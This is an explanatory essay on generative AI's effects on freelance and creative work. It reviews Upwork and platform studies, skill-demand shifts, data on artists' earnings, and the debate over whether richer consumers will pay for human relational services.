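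### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms such as Upwork are a good place to look for early effects of AI. As Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out, clients there buy separate tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, and can stop without paying severance. An employer who automates one task in a job still needs somebody to do the rest.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders got each month fell 2% relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations, and their earnings fell 5.2%. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. Freelancers earned about $200 a month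 on Upwork on average, so a 5.2% loss was about $10. The true loss may have been larger, because the data leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023.

Good reviews and high past earnings didn't protect freelancers, and the most successful may have lost the most. A superstar market would produce the opposite result. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, this is probably because AI helped weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients had less reason to pay extra. A top copywriter also can't make up for lost clients by selling one text to everyone.

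The size of higher earners' extra loss is uncertain. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that monthly income fell by an additional 1.7% for every 1% of higher past earnings. If that were literally true, a freelancer who had earned 60% more than a colleague would have lost all their income, so the 1.7% probably refers to a much larger difference in past earnings.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, found bigger effects. They matched translators on a freelance platform with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, then compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. Relative to the designers, translators accepted 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less. Web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more.

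The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages. In the full sample, translators accepted no translation work in about four months out of five. The researchers analysed the logarithm of earnings, but zero has no logarithm, so they must have adjusted the empty months, for example by adding $1 to every total. The estimated percentage depends partly on which adjustment they used.

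Qiao and colleagues explained the contrast with a model in which AI first helps workers by making them faster and later hurts them by doing the job itself. Once AI passes this "inflection point", each further improvement makes workers worse off. When they compared the effects of ChatGPT's first version with those of GPT-4, some occupations went from gaining to losing, but none went the other way.

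Other early studies found losses in writing and image work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Demirci and colleagues, who found that postings for writing and coding jobs open to automation fell 21% relative to more manual work, and postings for image creation fell 17%. *AI and jobs* reviews another study, in which the number of writing and translation jobs fell faster than the number of active freelancers, so those who stayed faced more competition.

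### Which skills gained and which lost

Demand can rise for some kinds of work within a broad occupation while falling for others. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million job postings from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. Relative to skills that AI didn't affect, demand fell by 59% for writing "About Us" pages, 52% for property descriptions and similar texts, and 23% for translation between Western European languages. It rose by 24% for machine learning and by 179% for chatbots.

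Postings for replaceable skills fell by 7%, but by 25% relative to postings for unaffected skills, which were growing, so much of the measured loss was forgone growth. The decline was concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks, the kind of small commission freelancers use to fill gaps between larger projects.

Teutloff and colleagues also found that clients posted fewer jobs for novices in occupations where AI assists people instead of replacing them. One possible reason is that a company's own junior staff can now do this work with AI, so the company might stop hiring inexperienced freelancers while keeping its employees.

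More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022 were spending nothing on freelance marketplaces by the second quarter of 2025, according to *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026). The marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025.

AI is probably not the only reason spending on freelancers fell. Some companies hire a freelancer for one project and never need another. The sample includes only companies that were already customers in early 2022, so no new customers could replace them, and spending would have drifted down anyway. Stevens found the largest cuts among companies that had relied most on freelancers, but their spending had also been unusually high in late 2021, before ChatGPT. Spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85% of the total, over five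 times the share that freelance marketplaces lost, so most of that money can't have come from freelance budgets.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures for Upwork. The table shows each category's share of all postings in the first half of the year. The 2025 column is calculated from the changes reported in the paper.

| Category | 2025 | 2026 | Relative change |
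|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |

Postings on Upwork as a whole fell between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, so a category's share could grow without its number of postings growing. If the total had fallen by a quarter, for example, a category whose share grew by a third would have had exactly as many postings as before. Content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as the total.

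Web development lost 1.98 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, more than any other category. Since web developers had gained in 2023, the decline fits the prediction that AI helps an occupation before it replaces it. But mobile development gained 2.27 points, so clients may simply have asked for apps instead of websites.

Clients also seem to buy larger projects when AI is involved. Among postings in the same category and month, those that asked for AI skills or tools had fixed budgets about 52% higher than the rest. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours over the first 90 days, but the advertised rate was only about 1.5% higher.

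Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, interpret this as greater demand for labour. That may be right for the people who get the contracts. But suppose a client used to hire a writer, an illustrator and a video editor for ten hours each, and now hires only one of them, using AI tools, for 14 hours. The new contract is 40% larger than each of the old ones, but two people have lost their work and total hours have fallen by more than half. Measuring how many people the work supports would require data on how many freelancers earn a living from the platform each year.

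### Why artists' employment looks steadier

National statistics show much less disruption. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), a working paper that became a journal article in 2026, compared American artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024, using a score for the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could do or help with. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis gives scores of 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

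In the employers' survey, earnings after 2022 did slightly better in artistic occupations more exposed to language models, such as composing, than in less exposed ones, such as dancing. The difference is too small to distinguish from zero, but we would expect the more exposed occupations to have fallen behind if language models were destroying artists' incomes. Some estimates do show weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023. In a household survey that includes the self-employed, exposed artists' earnings rose modestly in 2023 and lost some of that gain in 2024.

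Their working hours rose more clearly. Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, suggests this could reflect more drafts and experiments. If an artist works 5% more hours for the same income, hourly pay falls by nearly 5%. But hours began rising in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only on 30 November of that year, so something else probably started the increase.

Dancers and actors are an awkward comparison group because theatres were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022 and American film actors were on strike for almost four months in 2023. Lower earnings for actors would make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison. The score also measures exposure to language models, while illustrators compete mainly with image generators. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis described the findings as "somewhat positive" but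 statistically uncertain, and said they covered only the early days of the technology.

The platform studies and the national statistics could both be right. A publisher might stop buying blog posts from freelancers and ask an employee to produce them with AI, which would reduce platform work and raise employees' hours. Averages for an occupation also miss people who leave it, as in the greeting-card example. And American surveys don't cover designers in Bangladesh who work for American clients, so some of the losses may have occurred abroad.

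### Whether richer buyers will pay for more human work

Imas expects plenty of work for people elsewhere even if many creative jobs disappear. When machines make goods cheaply, consumers can buy the same things and have money left over. Imas argues that they will spend much of it in the relational sector, where customers are paying partly for a person's involvement. Besides art and live performance, this sector includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality.

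Something similar happened when farming became more productive. About 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Food became cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent more on manufactured goods and later on services.

The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri (2021) separated two causes of such shifts. People may buy a different mix of things because they are richer (the income effect) or because one kind of product has become cheaper relative to another (the price effect). According to Imas, they attributed over 75% of past structural change to income effects. This matters because Imas's argument requires people to want more human services even though these will probably keep getting more expensive relative to goods, like Baumol's string quartet.

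However, the categories in this research were farming, manufacturing and services, not human and machine work. Services include streaming and online banking as well as nursing. The 75% figure is good evidence that people change what they buy as they get richer, but not that they will want a person to provide what they buy.

How much work this creates depends on where the savings go. Suppose a household spends $80 a week on goods that machines can make and $20 on services that people provide. The price of the goods falls by 90%, and the household buys twice as many. It now spends $16 on them (80 × 0.1 × 2), which frees $64. If half of the $64 goes to the services, spending on them rises from $20 to $52. If only 5% does, it rises to about $23.

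More spending creates jobs only to the extent that it pays for more work. Suppose the price of human services rose 50%. If spending on them rose from $20 to $52, it would buy 73% more of them than before. If it rose only to $23, it would buy about 23% less.

Imas supports the more hopeful case with American spending data. The richest fifth of households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer likewise found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

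### New products and missing incomes

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, objects that comparing rich and poor households today leaves out products that don't exist yet. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian in the distant past who knew only horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. That person might have expected people who grew richer to get enough horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest on singers. Instead, inventors created cars, computers and thousands of other products, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible.

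If Trammell is right, the 5% case in the household example is more likely, because new machine-made products would absorb most of the $64. He also interprets Hubmer's research differently from how Imas does. In his view, richer households buy more labour-intensive things, but technological development has still reduced labour's share of income.

Imas replied that singers and dancers are the wrong examples. If machines took over a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, but patients still paid extra to hear the diagnosis from a person, the doctor would belong to the relational sector. By this broad definition the sector is already large, because teaching, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

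That number doesn't show how many of the 50 million people have their jobs because customers want a human. Many work in services that machines could not provide. A parent hires a childminder partly because no robot can look after a toddler, so the growth of childcare is weak evidence of what parents would choose if one could. Imas's coffee example is a better test, because machines can make coffee. Starbucks automated more of its work, decided that this had been a mistake, and hired more baristas per store. But it also credited ceramic cups and better seats with keeping customers in its cafés, so it is unclear how much the baristas contributed.

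To settle the question, Imas wants researchers to measure how much more people would pay to keep a person in each part of a service. He told Patel that economists don't have this data. In experiments, people paid no premium for human-designed games or for a story they thought a person had written, which favours Trammell's pessimism for digital work.

Buyers also need an income. The makers of those goods no longer receive the $64 that the household saves, and one of them may live in the household. If the household's income fell from $100 to $60, it would have $24 left after paying $16 for automated goods and $20 for human services. Spending half of that on human services would raise the total spent on them to $32, compared with $52 at an income of $100. At an income of $36, the household could spend no more on human services than before.

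The machines' owners would receive some of the lost income, but they might not spend it on human services. Patel pointed out that the richest people keep most of their wealth invested, and investing in a data centre creates little demand for teachers or portrait painters. Imas expects owners to spend more if the returns on investment fall. Trammell and Patel think that a few people who always prefer to accumulate wealth could end up with most of it.

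Imas accepts that workers' share of national income may fall, and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. The sector could remain substantial even as many workers become poorer relative to owners of capital.

Preferences may change too. People who grow up with AI therapists may see no reason to pay for a human one. Imas responds that people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so evolution should preserve the preference. Even if this is right, evolution works over many generations, too slowly to help therapists who lose clients in the next decade.

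### Who would get the new jobs

An illustrator who took a new job in care or hospitality would have to retrain, might earn less, and would no longer be paid to draw. Imas gave Patel the example of American telephone operators. Companies gradually automated their work between 1920 and 1940, and most of them found other jobs, but at lower pay.

The new jobs may also be in a different country from the workers who need them. Imas says that the argument works best for rich countries and is more worrying for poorer countries that sell goods to them. If American spending moves from digital design to personal service, a freelancer in Bangladesh who designs logos for Chicago restaurants loses customers and can't take a job waiting tables there without emigrating.

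Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, raises a different concern, that relational jobs will go to people with the right relationships. Her examples include the French court at Versailles, wealthy women volunteers in an American city in the 1980s, and a working-class Italian neighbourhood in 1950s Boston. All three groups were close-knit, but suspicious of outsiders and preoccupied with status. The comparison is loose, since the courtiers and volunteers were not competing for wages. Nurses and teachers also have to qualify through training, so connections are likely to matter more for private chefs, portrait painters and others whose clients choose them personally.
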